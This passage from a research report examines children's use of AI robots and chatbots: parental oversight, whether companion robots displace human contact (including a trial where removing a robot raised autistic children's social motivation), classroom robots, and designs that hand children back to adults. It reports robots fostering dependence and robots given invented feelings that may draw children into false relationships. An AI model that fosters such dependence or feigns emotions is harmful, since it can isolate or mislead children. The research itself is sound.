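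| Whether a parent may read a conversation | The child knows that a parent can read it | The child knows what a parent can read and what triggers an alert | The child decides, unless someone may be in danger |

Adults can often respect a refusal before a child is old enough to give informed consent. In Ho and colleagues' study, parents signed the consent forms, but the researchers also asked the children, aged three to five, whether they agreed to take part. Little is lost if adults stop a storytelling robot when a child says no. A school can't let a child's refusal decide whether it looks into a possible disability, but the refusal may show that the child is frightened or doesn't understand what an assessment involves.

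Age is a poorer guide to what some disabled children can decide. *Ethical Use of Assistive Technology for Adolescents with Cognitive Disabilities* (2026), a review of 20 documents, reports that caregivers often misjudge these teenagers' ability to make decisions. It recommends supported decision-making, in which adults help the teenager understand a choice instead of making it for them. Adults can use pictures and videos, and give the teenager repeated chances to ask questions. The review didn't formally assess the quality of its sources, so it is better evidence of what people recommend than of what works.

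In one of the review's examples, a teenager refuses to wear a device meant to help regulate their behaviour because they find it intrusive or stigmatising. The review asks adults to consider the teenager's stage of development and abilities, and the possible long-term effects of overriding the refusal. It also says genuine consent requires the freedom to refuse without punishment, and warns against consulting teenagers when their answer can't change anything. Asking for the teenager's opinion is mostly a formality if the school has already bought the device and written it into their timetable.

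Silence isn't good evidence of agreement. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, people with severe impairment seemed to have fewer complaints about restrictions, and many of these accounts came from caregivers. These people may have accepted the restrictions, or they may have found them harder to notice or object to. An adult supervising a child who doesn't speak should therefore watch for signs of refusal, such as turning away from the robot or pushing it aside.

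Adults can also reduce their control as a child shows good judgement. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* proposes relaxing oversight for people who consistently decide well when the stakes are low, explaining why a particular decision needs approval, and letting people say which decisions they feel able to make themselves. For a teenager, this could start with choosing exercises and setting reminders. Zhao adds that ways of asking for help should be visible, voluntary and adjustable, so that teenagers can get an adult's advice without an adult always watching. Nobody seems to have tested whether arrangements like these lead to better decisions about children.

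### What if the adults disagree, or nobody is available?

Adults may disagree about a child because they have seen the child in different settings. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* points out that clinicians mainly saw patients in clinics, while relatives saw them at home every day, so their accounts of the same person could differ without either being wrong. Similarly, a child may chat happily with a robot at home and ignore it in a noisy classroom. A parent and a teacher who disagree about the child's language should compare what each has seen before arguing about the software's recommendation.

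If they still disagree, someone has to decide what happens in the meantime. Requiring everyone to agree would give each adult a veto, even over help that the child needs. It seems better to treat decisions differently according to how they affect the child. Extra reading practice can start while the adults talk because it is easy to stop, but a move to a lower group should wait because it closes off options. The child's view should count too, especially if the child is old enough to explain it.

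Some disputes need an outsider, because the adults may all agree and still be wrong about the child. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants independent institutions to be able to investigate children's complaints about digital technology. Few ten-year-olds would write to such a body, so a school could also name a staff member whom any pupil can ask to review a decision that the staff member wasn't involved in.

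There may also be no capable adult available. In Ho and colleagues' study, 19 of the 20 parents said work or other commitments sometimes made them unavailable, and these families were mostly well off. Other parents may work nights, be ill, or not read the language the software uses. But a parent who can't check one thing may still be able to check another. A mother who can't follow the maths, for example, can still say that a story about a fire would terrify her son.

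Requiring parents to confirm everything could hurt the children who already have the least support. If a platform recommends extra reading help but waits for a parent to approve it in an app, a child whose parent never opens the app gets no help. The school could avoid this by starting the help unless a parent objects, and by sending more serious decisions, such as a change of group, to a named teacher if no parent replies within a week. At home there may be no other adult to ask, so a robot should only do activities that an adult has already approved and should not make consequential decisions.

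## Do these tools replace human contact or add to it?

Even when an adult carefully checks a tool's decisions, the tool may still replace some of the child's contact with people.

People who argue about "replacement" often mean different things by it.

| Meaning | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff | A school leaves a teaching assistant's post empty because it has a robot | Staff numbers and hours before and after the purchase |
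| Less time with people | A child talks to a robot at bedtime instead of a parent | A diary of how the child spends the day |
| Weaker motivation to seek people | A child stops asking others to play, even when they are free | How often the child approaches people when the tool is absent |

Any of these can happen without the others. A school might cut a staff post without making any child less sociable. A child who spends an hour a day with a robot may be giving up only an hour of television. A child could get as much attention from adults as before but stop asking for it.

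### The Sharkeys' warning

In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey warned about robots that look after young children while their parents are busy. A parent who puts a small child in front of the television has to keep checking on them, but a robot that follows the child, warns of danger and keeps talking could allow much longer absences.

The Sharkeys expected children to accept this, because children readily treat robots as friends. They describe toddlers in a day-care centre who hugged a humanoid robot and looked after it. In another study, when a robot didn't answer children aged five to 13, they said it was deaf, shy or asleep. Researchers showed them how the robot worked, but this didn't seem to change their minds.

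The Sharkeys' main concern is attachment, the emotional bond through which a child finds comfort and safety in a carer. A secure attachment depends on the carer noticing what the child needs and responding suitably. A robot can respond quickly to crying, but a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from a child who has suffered abuse. They argue that a child left mostly with a robot would form an insecure attachment at best, and might develop an attachment disorder.

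They accept some illusions, such as a puppet show, which also encourages small children to believe that objects have minds but does no harm. They think a robot's illusion becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

The Sharkeys also consider the argument that a robot is better than nothing, and accept that this might be true in conditions as bad as those in Romania's orphanages. In Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, baby monkeys took comfort from a cloth-covered dummy mother and explored more bravely when it was there, but they still didn't develop normally. The Sharkeys fear that "better than nothing" will become an excuse to buy robots for places that need more staff and better regulation.

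The argument about attachment mostly concerns children under five in the regular or near-exclusive care of a robot, a narrower group than the paper's title suggests. The Sharkeys do not object to robots as toys, in therapy or as a way to interest pupils in engineering, and they think occasional care by a robot may do no more harm than a few hours of television. They had no direct evidence of harm, because it would be unethical to leave children with robots for long enough to find out.

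### What do defenders say?

In 2010, *Interaction Studies* (volume 11, issue 2) published the Sharkeys' paper with several replies. In one reply, *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Joanna Bryson agreed with many of their points but thought they exaggerated the danger. She argued that because no company wants to be liable for harming a child, manufacturers would sell robots as toys or monitors and tell parents to supervise. She thought parents would treat a robot much as they treat television, perhaps using it too much but not mistaking it for a carer.

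Bryson's prediction about marketing looks optimistic, since the Sharkeys had already found a website recommending a Hello Kitty robot to people with little time for their child. Her prediction about parents has more support. In the picture-book study by Ho and colleagues, parents who had time mostly expected to take part or stay nearby.

Bryson also suggests that robots may change how many children one adult can manage without exhaustion. A parent of three would welcome this, but it would also give a nursery with a tight budget a reason to employ fewer people. Her reply therefore answers the worry about attachment better than the worry about staffing. In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, a response to their critics, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) wrote that they had wanted to start a conversation between disciplines and found themselves in the middle ground.

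Another defence is that many children have no tutor or therapist for these tools to replace. Alabdulkareem, Alhakbani and Al-Nafjan (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children with Autism*, note that a shortage of specialist centres and professionals limits the care autistic children receive. Without a robot, a child on a waiting list may go another six months with no help. *A Comparison of Social Robot to Tablet and Teacher* makes a similar argument about schools, citing an older UN estimate that the world needed to recruit almost 69 million teachers by 2030.

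This argument is strong for a child on the waiting list today, but weaker as a case for long-term policy, because buying the robot can affect how long the list stays. Suppose a school without a speech therapist buys a robot, then asks for money to hire a therapist the following year. The education authority might refuse because the school already has provision, in which case the robot would have replaced the therapist the school wanted to hire.

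Defenders also see robots' predictability as an advantage. People can be hard to read, and they lose patience. An autistic child who finds conversation overwhelming could practise taking turns with a robot before trying it with a classmate. Other learners may benefit too. *Social robots* (De Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a student who felt comfortable practising English with a robot because it was "just a toy".

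Bryson saw a risk in the same predictability. She expected some children to prefer a machine's reliable responses, just as some now prefer animals or books, and feared that this could become a lifelong preference for machines over people. Whether a predictable partner helps children move towards contact with people depends on transfer, which means using a skill when the tool is absent. One way to test for transfer is to remove the robot and see whether the child still uses the skill.

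### A trial that took the robot away

In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had been using Qrobot at home for three months at most. Qrobot is an ordinary consumer product, a penguin-shaped desktop robot that chats, tells stories, sets quizzes and asks children to name the feelings shown in pictures. The families followed no therapy programme.

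After a first round of tests, the researchers randomly assigned 20 children to keep the robot and 20 to go without it for eight weeks. Parents or guardians in the second group stored the robot out of sight and reach. Most children who kept the robot continued to use it daily or almost daily.

The researchers repeated the tests after four and eight weeks. Guardians filled in questionnaires about the child's empathy, anxiety and social motivation (how much the child seeks and enjoys company). The children looked at pictures of people's eyes and judged what each person was feeling, for a score out of 28. They also answered questions about their own anxiety and low mood. The researchers had to read these questions aloud to 28 of the 40 children at the start, and treat the answers as exploratory.

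The table shows average scores at the start and after eight weeks. The last column gives the gap between the groups at eight weeks, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Kept the robot | Lost the robot | Gap at eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | 1.75, better without the robot |
| Reading emotions from eyes | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | 1.08, better without the robot |
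| Empathy | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | 0.90, better without the robot |
| Anxiety, rated by guardians | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | 0.92, better with the robot |
| Anxiety and low mood, rated by children | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | 2.30, better with the robot |

These differences are large. A gap of 0.90 means the average child in the better group scored above about 82% of the other group. But only 37 children had usable results at the end, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the empathy gap runs from 0.22 to 1.57.

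On average, anxiety stayed the same among children who lost the robot and fell among those who kept it. One guardian said the child had asked for the robot a few times and adapted after about a week. Social motivation rose by more than eight points in the group that lost the robot and fell by nearly five in the group that kept it.

The interviews include examples of this at home. One boy who kept the robot took it into a corner when guests visited. Another could answer its questions about emotions correctly, but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. Among the children who lost the robot, one boy began bringing picture books to his mother and sometimes tried to join other children at the playground. A girl covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest.

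The children who kept Qrobot rated it 98 out of 100 for ease of use, so bad design or unpopularity doesn't explain the problem. Meng and colleagues suggest a "comfort trap", in which a robot that is predictable, undemanding and always available calms a child but also gives the child less reason to practise with people, who are none of these things. This is close to what Bryson predicted, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis because they didn't measure it directly.

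### What else could explain the result?

Every child in the trial had already used Qrobot, so it tested the effect of losing a robot rather than getting one. Perhaps the earlier practice had taught the children something that they began to use with people once the robot was gone. If so, a robot that a family uses for a few months and then puts away might do more good than no robot at all, which would partly support the defenders. A third group of children who had never had a robot could have tested this.

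Parents may also have changed their own behavior. Eleven of the 18 guardians who put the robot away and completed the trial described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors. Nine described more time on tablets or television. The gains could have come from the extra attention, in which case a family might get them by reading together more and keeping the robot. But these parents might never have read more if the robot had still been there to keep the child busy.

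The trial didn't measure how long the children spent with the robot or with other people, so it can't establish whether the robot took time away from human contact. Its evidence about the children's motivation to seek out people is better, but also has problems.

The guardians knew which group their child was in. A parent who has just hidden a favourite robot may look harder for signs that doing so helped, which could raise the ratings of social motivation and empathy. The eye-reading task is less open to this bias because it relied on the children's answers, and the same group did better on it. However, a child who can judge feelings from a picture will not necessarily comfort a sister or walk up to a stranger in a playground.

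By chance, the children who lost the robot also had a longer history of autism, about 21 months on average compared with 15 for the other children. They may already have had more help and been more ready to turn to people. Adjusting for the length of this history and for age made little difference to the results.

The trial gives fairly good reason to doubt that a companion robot alone will lead autistic children towards people. It is much weaker evidence that robots in general make children less sociable, because it tested one product for eight weeks and didn't follow the children afterwards.

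For a family that already owns such a robot, a break of a few weeks seems a reasonable experiment, because they can bring it back. Meng and colleagues asked guardians to watch for lasting distress, such as weeks of poor sleep, and families should do the same. Lower anxiety is also a benefit, and for a very anxious child it may matter more than a gain in social motivation. If the robot is designed to send the child back to people, families might not have to choose between the two.

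### Why do reviews of autism therapy look better?

Reviews of robot-assisted autism therapy are more favourable. Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, found eight studies from 2020 onwards, all of which reported some benefit. In a Greek study of 51 children aged 6 to 12, children improved with or without a robot in their sessions, but their social interaction improved more with one. In a Hong Kong trial of 60 children, those who worked with a robot became better at starting social interactions.

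The robots in these studies were used differently from Qrobot. A study typically included about nine sessions averaging 25 minutes each, or less than four hours in total, usually spent on planned exercises. A robot that a child uses every day can take much more time away from people, so the therapy results and the withdrawal trial may both be right.

The therapy studies also have weaknesses. They averaged 36 participants, and Tsapanou and colleagues found little long-term data. The Greek study, for example, had no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the children still used their new skills with friends or family months later.

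One of the eight studies compared a robot dog with a real dog in therapy sessions for children with autism or Down syndrome. The children who had the real dog improved more in regulating their emotions and in tuning in to the emotions of others, but the two groups did not clearly differ in other social skills. A robot dog might still be useful for a child who is allergic to dogs or afraid of them.

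Earlier research suggested that a robot could hold a child's attention without improving much else. Alabdulkareem and colleagues reviewed 38 articles, including 24 experiments. In one 2012 experiment by Lee's team, autistic children interacted more intensively with a talking robot than with the experimenter. The robot's face and moving limbs drew the children's attention and helped with their facial expressions, but not with other social communication skills.

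Adults may affect whether these tools replace human contact or add to it. Behaviorist Book Club's *The Effects of Robots on Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a summary for practitioners, covers a 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues that pooled 14 studies with 408 autistic children. It reports large gains and advises teachers to stay closely involved. A therapist in the room can ask a child to try with a person what they just did with the robot. Qrobot's users had no therapist, and the researchers didn't record how often a parent joined in.

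### Do robots teach well without a teacher?

A 2026 meta-analysis by de Winter and colleagues collected 146 studies in which people of any age learned something from a physical robot and then took a test. Only 78 of the studies had a comparison group, and those 78 had 4,819 participants in total. In an article about robots in classrooms, the Hindustan Times reported that the meta-analysis found benefits only when a teacher was present, but the results are more complicated than that.

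| What the robot was compared with | Average difference in test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No training | +0.75 |
| An unrelated or sham task | +0.38 |
| A tablet, computer or virtual robot | +0.20 |
| A human teacher, when the robot worked beside a teacher | +0.88 |
| A human teacher, when the robot worked alone | −0.06 |

The last figure, a difference of almost zero, means that people taught by a robot alone scored about as well, on average, as people taught by a person. De Winter and colleagues describe this as no benefit, which is correct for a school that already has a teacher. In about three-quarters of the 78 studies the robot worked without a teacher, and learners did much better with a robot than with no training, so robots can teach some things without a teacher present.

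The value of a robot depends heavily on what it replaces. The comparison with no training supports providing robots for children without a tutor. The comparison with human teachers is poor evidence for saving money on staff, though it could tempt a school to do so. The tests covered cognitive skills such as vocabulary and maths, and the meta-analysis left out social skills and well-being. De Winter and colleagues add that current robots often can't manage a class, deal with spontaneous questions or cope with unexpected events.

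The result for robots working beside teachers needs some caution too. A class with a teacher and a robot has more resources than a class with only a teacher, and the robot's novelty alone may sometimes have helped. Not all the studies assigned learners at random. The average benefit across all comparisons was 0.53 in studies from outside Europe but only 0.17 in European studies, and the type of comparison didn't explain the gap. De Winter and colleagues suspect that successful studies are more likely to get published.

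The review's search ended in September 2024, so it probably covers few robots that use recent language models. It also excluded studies of autistic learners and people with learning disabilities.

Even a real benefit from working beside a teacher wouldn't guarantee more human contact. In an invented class of 28 pupils, the teacher spends 20 minutes of a 40-minute lesson leading a vocabulary drill and the other 20 helping pupils one at a time, about 43 seconds each. If a robot leads the drill, the teacher can help individuals for the whole lesson, about 86 seconds each. If the school then merges two such classes under one teacher, it saves a salary, but each pupil is back to 43 seconds. Test scores might be equally good either way, so a school that wants to protect human contact has to decide in advance how it will use the time a robot saves.

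### What would a link between AI companions and loneliness mean?

AI companions are chatbots or robots that people use for friendship or company. Even if lonely children are more likely to use them, the companions may not be causing the loneliness. Lonely children may be more likely to look for a companion, or something else, such as bullying or a move to a new school, may lead to both loneliness and companion use.

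Such a link can be misleading. In an invented group of 1,000 children, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely children use an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, as are 100 (14%) of the 700 children who don't use one. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the companions haven't changed how anyone feels.

The same comparison can hide a benefit. If the companions relieved the loneliness of 30 of those 100 users, 23% of users would still be lonely, well above the 14% of non-users. Companion use would still correlate with loneliness in a survey, even though the companions had reduced it.

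Bryson made a similar point in her reply to the Sharkeys. She argued that even if children who prefer to interact with AI turn out to be more introverted, this wouldn't prove that AI is bad for them, because AI may give them stability and comfort. The same finding would also be consistent with AI harming them. Following the same children over time would help show whether the loneliness or the companion came first. Randomly assigning some children to use a companion, or to stop using one, would give better evidence of cause.

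The Qrobot trial used random assignment but didn't measure loneliness. Its results suggest that researchers should ask about more than how a child feels, because the children who kept the robot became both less anxious and less motivated to seek company. A companion might likewise comfort a lonely teenager every evening while making them less likely to phone a friend. Researchers would miss the second effect if they asked only whether the companion helps.

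### The robot called Sally

In 2026, the school district of Salamanca, a small community on Seneca Nation land in New York State, planned to bring a humanoid robot into its high school. Jungco (2026) reported in June on the plans of the robot's maker, Realbotix, in *US Firm’s Humanoid Robot Teaching Assistant to Support 500 Students in 2026*. According to the Post Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026), the district announced the pilot on 10 July, which would use a robot and a digital avatar to support teaching in science, technology and related subjects.

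The robot, nicknamed Sally, cost nearly $60,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026). It has long dark hair and can move its arms and hands but can't walk. Mark Beehler, the superintendent, said students struggling to program a circuit board could ask Sally for an explanation. Students would also learn to maintain the robot. The pilot included a virtual teaching assistant and a tutoring program for use at home. The Hindustan Times reported that the avatar would be available to students at any hour.

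Beehler's main argument was that the robot would give students in Salamanca access to new technology, which they usually have to travel one or two hours to see. He hoped it would encourage them to study robotics and AI. He insisted that a robot could never replace a person in a school.

Others weren't reassured. Melinda Person, president of the state teachers' union, said that students needed "real relationships with caring adults". She also objected to the maker's links with a sex-doll company, though Realbotix and the district said the businesses operate separately. A former student wanted the district to hire more people instead. Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, pointed out that the district had told her office the robot wouldn't deliver lessons, but a presentation to the school board had called it a "tutoring platform".

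Parents and officials also asked what would happen to students' data. The district replied that Sally wouldn't record conversations, collect personal information or send data to Realbotix. In late July it put the pilot on hold. Beam (2026), in *Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold*, reported that the district cited stronger data privacy agreements with the state education department. The district also promised to keep consulting the community. The pilot was still on hold in early August.

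Unionised teachers also feared that the robot was a first step towards replacing them, but no report suggests that the district had cut a post or planned to. Sally also could not have taken up much of each student's time. If 500 students shared the robot equally over a six-hour school day, each would get 43 seconds. Most of the public argument was about the robot, although the avatar and the home tutoring program could take up far more time because any number of students could use them every evening.

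The official reason for the pause was privacy, so a data agreement could allow the pilot to restart before anyone has settled whether it would reduce human contact. Before a restart, the district could record how many hours its staff spend with students and how often students ask a teacher or classmate for help. Without this baseline, it would be hard to tell later whether Sally had changed either.

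## Which designs lead children back to other people?

A parent can oversee a robot by approving its messages from a phone while away from the child. Reading beside the child gives them company, even if the parent approves none of the robot's messages.

Huawei's companion robot for children aged three to 12 makes it easy for parents to supervise from a distance. According to Pauwels's UNICEF-supported case study, *Huawei's Education Companion Robot*, parents can use a phone to see what the child does with the robot, delete past chats and choose whose calls it accepts. Suppose a parent could also use the phone every Sunday to approve a week of bedtime stories. If the robot then told stories for 20 minutes a night and the parent stopped reading to the child, the child would lose 140 minutes a week with the parent. This arrangement would still satisfy the double-check principle, because an adult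 had approved every story. Approving the stories may even encourage the parent to leave, because a parent who trusts them has less reason to stay in the room.

The human tutors in Robinson and colleagues' reading trials kept pupils company but didn't check the platform's choice of stories. Having someone confirm each story might have improved the choices, but the pupils who worked alone would still have had no one to talk to.

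Families could apply the double-check principle to the amount of use as well as the content. For example, a robot might need a parent's approval before going from one story a night to three. This would limit the child's time with the robot, but it wouldn't by itself bring in another person. Huawei's robot includes games and reading activities that need a parent, though a busy family could presumably skip them.

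### A robot that gets families talking

A robot can join a conversation between a parent and child instead of talking to the child alone. MIT Media Lab's *Personal Robots research on front cover of Science Robotics March 2025 issue* describes a study that put robots in the homes of 70 families with young children for a few months. The robot joined in as parent and child read together and talked about the story.

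The researchers' public dataset, *Data from: Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025), covers 71 parent-child pairs who completed the study. Each pair had six reading sessions, with an assessment before and after. The study compared three kinds of robot:

- a passive robot that only listened
- an active robot that used a fixed strategy for joining in
- an active robot that switched between strategies.

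The researchers measured how long the parent and child talked, how many turns they took, and what share of their speech was conversation rather than reading aloud. If a parent read for eight minutes and chatted for two, conversation made up 20% of the parent's speech. These measures are useful for detecting substitution, because a robot that took over the conversation would leave parent and child with fewer turns.

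Parents and children talked for longer and had better conversations when the robot took an active part. Families whose parents weren't native English speakers benefited more from the robot that switched strategies, while families with native-speaking parents did better with the one that kept to a fixed strategy. A library that lent out only one version would therefore help some families more than others.

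The comparison shows that an active robot gets families talking more than a silent one does, but because all three groups had a robot, it doesn't show whether families talk more with a robot than with only a book. The most convincing evidence of transfer would be families who kept talking this way after the robot was gone.

### Does a robot need invented feelings?

To make children feel close to a robot, designers often give it invented feelings and friends. If children learn just as well from a robot that says it is a machine, designers have less reason to encourage that closeness.

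Wright, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning* with 52 pupils aged nine and ten at three Chicago schools. The lessons taught a method for solving problems with other people: say what the problem is, think of solutions, explore what each would lead to, and pick one. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to three groups. Two groups had four one-to-one lessons with a robot over two weeks, on top of their ordinary class lessons. The third had only the class lessons.

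Two robots used the same voice and movements and asked the same questions. One told stories about its own life and said it enjoyed spending time with its robot friends. The other told the same stories about other people and said it had no feelings.

| Group | Pupils | Average test score before, out of 9 | Average test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with invented feelings | 17 | 5.67 | 7.20 |
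| Plainly factual robot | 18 | 4.65 | 6.88 |
| Class lessons only | 17 | 4.76 | 5.24 |

Pupils in both robot groups improved more than those who had only class lessons. To allow for different starting scores, the researchers divided each pupil's gain by the largest gain possible for that pupil, so a pupil who went from 5 to 7 out of 9 scored 0.5. The averages were 0.42 with the fictional robot and 0.56 with the factual one, and a statistical test supported treating the two as equivalent.

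In the third and fourth lessons, pupils used the lesson's ideas more when talking to the factual robot. They may have learned more from it. But these lessons asked pupils to judge possible solutions, and Wright and colleagues suggest that some may have held back with the other robot to avoid hurting its feelings.

Invented feelings seem to have been unnecessary, but the experiment doesn't show that honesty prevents attachment. Pupils felt about equally close to both robots, enjoyed them about equally and told them similar amounts about themselves. Four lessons may also be too few for a strong attachment to form.

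Of the pupils who had a robot, 74% said they would rather learn this subject with it than with their whole class. They may have liked the individual attention more than the robot itself, since none of them could choose one-to-one lessons with a person. The class-only group had no extra lessons, so extra teaching time could also explain much of the improvement.

It's less clear whether the lessons helped pupils get on with other people. Pupils' ratings of their own social skills and sense of belonging in class didn't clearly change. Teachers' ratings didn't either, but teachers completed both rounds for only 24 of the 52 pupils. Nobody recorded whether pupils used the method in a real argument.

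The robot lessons took pupils out of class without their teachers, although a researcher stayed within earshot. Sarah Sebo, who oversaw the research, says in the University of Chicago article *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend to be human?* that the aim is to extend a teacher's reach without replacing the teacher. Near the end of each lesson, the robot asked the child to share a personal experience related to the topic. It could serve Sebo's aim better by instead helping the child prepare to tell that story to a teacher or friend.

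### Children look to the adult beside them

Young children often glance at a familiar adult when they are unsure how to react, which psychologists call social referencing. *Comparing the Effects of a Different Social Partner (Social Robot vs. Human)* (2021) measured this in 20 German children aged four and five. Each child had four sessions over two weeks with either a small humanoid robot or a woman they didn't know. The partner told a story and taught the child words such as "quittengelb" (quince yellow). A parent sat beside the child throughout.

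Children with the robot looked at their parent about three times a minute, while children with the woman did so less than once a minute. The difference appeared in every session, and children with the robot didn't look at their parent noticeably less as they got used to it.

Some children looked at their parent when the robot took too long to reply, or before they uncovered a picture at its request. Others seemed to be sharing their surprise when the robot pointed at something, or their pleasure when they remembered a word. The robot hadn't replaced the parent as someone these children turned to.

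However, the researchers had asked parents not to talk, so the experiment can show how often children sought an adult's attention but not what difference a reply would have made. It was also small, with 11 children in the robot group and nine in the other. The woman tried to hold back nods and praise to match the robot, but she couldn't suppress them completely. Her nods and praise may have reassured the children enough that they needed their parents less.

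Some of the children's glances at their parents came from the robot's shortcomings. An experimenter controlled it from behind the child, which made its replies slower than a person's. If better robots reply faster and nod at the right moments, children may look at their parents less often, even though the robot teaches better. A designer who wants parents involved would then have to include them deliberately, for example by having the robot pause after a new colour word so the parent can say where the child has seen that colour.

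Such a pause is useful only if the adult is paying attention. A parent who sits beside the child but answers emails will miss most of the glances, so a record that a parent was "present" is a rough measure of contact.

### AI that helps the adult

Another approach is to keep the AI system away from the child and use it to help the adult. *Scaffolding the Scaffolder* describes GABRIEL, a system that reviews how a parent reads with a child. The parent records a short session on a phone. Afterwards, the software describes important moments, scores them on established scales, and points out some strengths and one thing to think about. It never talks to the child or interrupts the reading.

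The researchers tried GABRIEL with families in Colombia. As they improved its video processing and built in more psychological theory, its scores came closer to those of trained observers. *Cognitive inference as the main predictor of AI reliability* compares GABRIEL's ratings of 156 ten-minute play sessions in Uruguay with experts' ratings. Agreement with experts is a sensible first test. The next step, which the team plans to take, is to study whether parents read differently after seeing the feedback.

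*Chat2Learn*, a proof-of-concept study with 63 parent-child pairs, examines a simpler tool: text messages with open-ended questions for parents to ask their children. The messages are meant to help a tired parent who is willing to talk but can't think of a topic. Using them takes far less effort than reviewing a robot's questions before a session.

*Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru* (Fink, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such support, a trial in rural Peru with 2,461 caregivers, mostly mothers, whose babies were three to nine months old. Researchers randomly assigned whole communities to a parenting chatbot, home visits every two weeks, or no added service. The chatbot used AI to choose expert-written activities and advice to send to the caregiver's phone.

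| | Parenting chatbot | Home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in child development at about two and a half, in standard deviations | 0.11 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.30) |
| Change in reported reading, singing and play, in standard deviations | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12) | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.39) |
| Cost per child over 18 months | $41 | $654 |

Children benefited from both the home visits and the chatbot, and the chatbot was far cheaper. But only the home visits clearly increased how much caregivers said they read, sang and played with their children. When researchers watched caregivers and children together, they found no clear improvement from either programme. The trial is good evidence that supporting an adult can help a child develop, but weak evidence that the chatbot brought caregivers and children closer. Home visitors also give parents company, which these measures don't cover.

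Even a tool for parents can distract them from the child. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From "quantifying the child" to "supporting the caregiver"*, warn about "technoference", where a parent checks an app to find out what a baby needs instead of watching the baby. They argue that AI at home should handle jobs such as meal planning and schedules, leaving parents more time for their children. They want trials to test whether parents spend the saved time with their children or on another screen.

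GABRIEL doesn't interrupt the reading because it gives feedback afterward. It also resembles video feedback, which Xu and colleagues report can make parents more responsive to their children, by 0.34 standard deviations in a review of earlier trials. But GABRIEL gives parents a score, which may lead some to treat bedtime reading as a test. If so, the written feedback would probably be more helpful without the score.

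### Handing the child to a person

A system that talks directly to a child can still be designed to lead the child to another person. *Design Principles and Observable Indicators for AI-Enabled Pedagogical Accompaniment* describes Amico, a prototype that takes the form of a digital agent and, where feasible, a social robot. Amico is meant to be a "relational bridge" that helps a learner prepare to approach a person and then stops.

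In one example, a learner thinks they understood a lesson but can't explain it and is afraid to ask. Amico then goes through these steps:

1. It asks what the learner wants to be able to do.
2. It suggests one to three small actions, such as writing a two-line question or finding the step where the confusion starts.
3. It asks the learner to choose a person or group to approach, such as a teacher or a classmate.
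4. It drafts a short message the learner can use.
5. It closes the conversation with a plan for the next step.

This is more useful than "ask your teacher", because a shy child who hears that may still not know what to say.

Amico records a "transition attempt" when the learner chooses a person, and a "follow-through" when the learner reports taking the step or an adult confirms it. If 80 of 100 learners choose a person but only 20 speak to them, a designer who counts attempts would report 80% success, even though most learners never got help.

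The pilot had 30 participants in Italy and China, ranging from children to adults in their sixties, and 20 sessions overseen by a facilitator. It didn't systematically check whether participants went on to contact someone, though facilitators' observations suggested that some did. The author, Pier Paolo Benedetti, has leading roles in the organisations that took part, and presents the results as exploratory. They suggest that people can use the design, but don't show that it increases human contact.

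A handoff also depends on somebody being free. If a fractions platform sent each pupil in a class of 28 to the teacher twice in a 50-minute lesson, for two minutes each time, the teacher would need 112 minutes. Sending a quarter of the pupils once each would take 14. A school should therefore set the threshold for sending a child to the teacher according to how many children its staff can help, as well as how badly the child is stuck. Classmates could answer some of the fractions questions, but a child who says they are being hurt needs an adult immediately.

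The system also has to give the child something useful to do while they wait for the adult, such as an exercise on another topic. It should keep the request open until the adult responds, because closing it as soon as the alert is sent could leave the child without anyone to help.

### Limits on exclusive use

Amico also limits how often and for how long people can use it. It treats repeated sessions and ignored closing messages as warning signs of dependence, and responds by reducing the interaction and recommending contact with a person. Attempts to prolong a session were rare in the pilot, but the sessions were short and had a facilitator, so they are weak evidence of what a lonely 12-year-old would do alone at home.

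A robot can record how long a child spends with it, but usually not how long the child spends with other people. An hour a day might be harmless for a child who plays football with friends every afternoon, while twenty minutes might be more worrying for a child who has stopped speaking to classmates. A warning about heavy use should therefore prompt an adult to find out whether the robot has become the child's only company.

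If a robot just switches off after 30 minutes, a child with nobody else around is left alone. A time limit works better when it leads into a planned activity with someone else, such as feeding the dog with a brother or calling a grandparent. The planned activity also makes the ending less abrupt for an autistic child who finds sudden changes hard.

### Planning for the robot to leave

*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a social robot by taking it away and seeing how the child then behaves with people, whereas companies often judge a product by how much people use it. The proposal comes from the Qrobot trial, in which children whose robot was taken away became more socially motivated but no less anxious.

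Meng and colleagues recommend that designers aim for transfer from the start. A robot could gradually do less, give the child tasks to share with someone else, and hand over to a parent at planned moments. These ideas are reasonable, but the trial tested none of them. It removed the robot all at once, so it can't show whether a gradual reduction would keep more of the comfort or lead to less contact with people.

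The size of the benefit is also uncertain. This paper reports a final social-motivation score of 37.2 for the children who lost the robot, but the team's other paper on the trial reports 41.2. Both are well above the score for children who kept the robot.

Here is an invented plan for a child who practises taking turns with a robot:

| Weeks | What the robot does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
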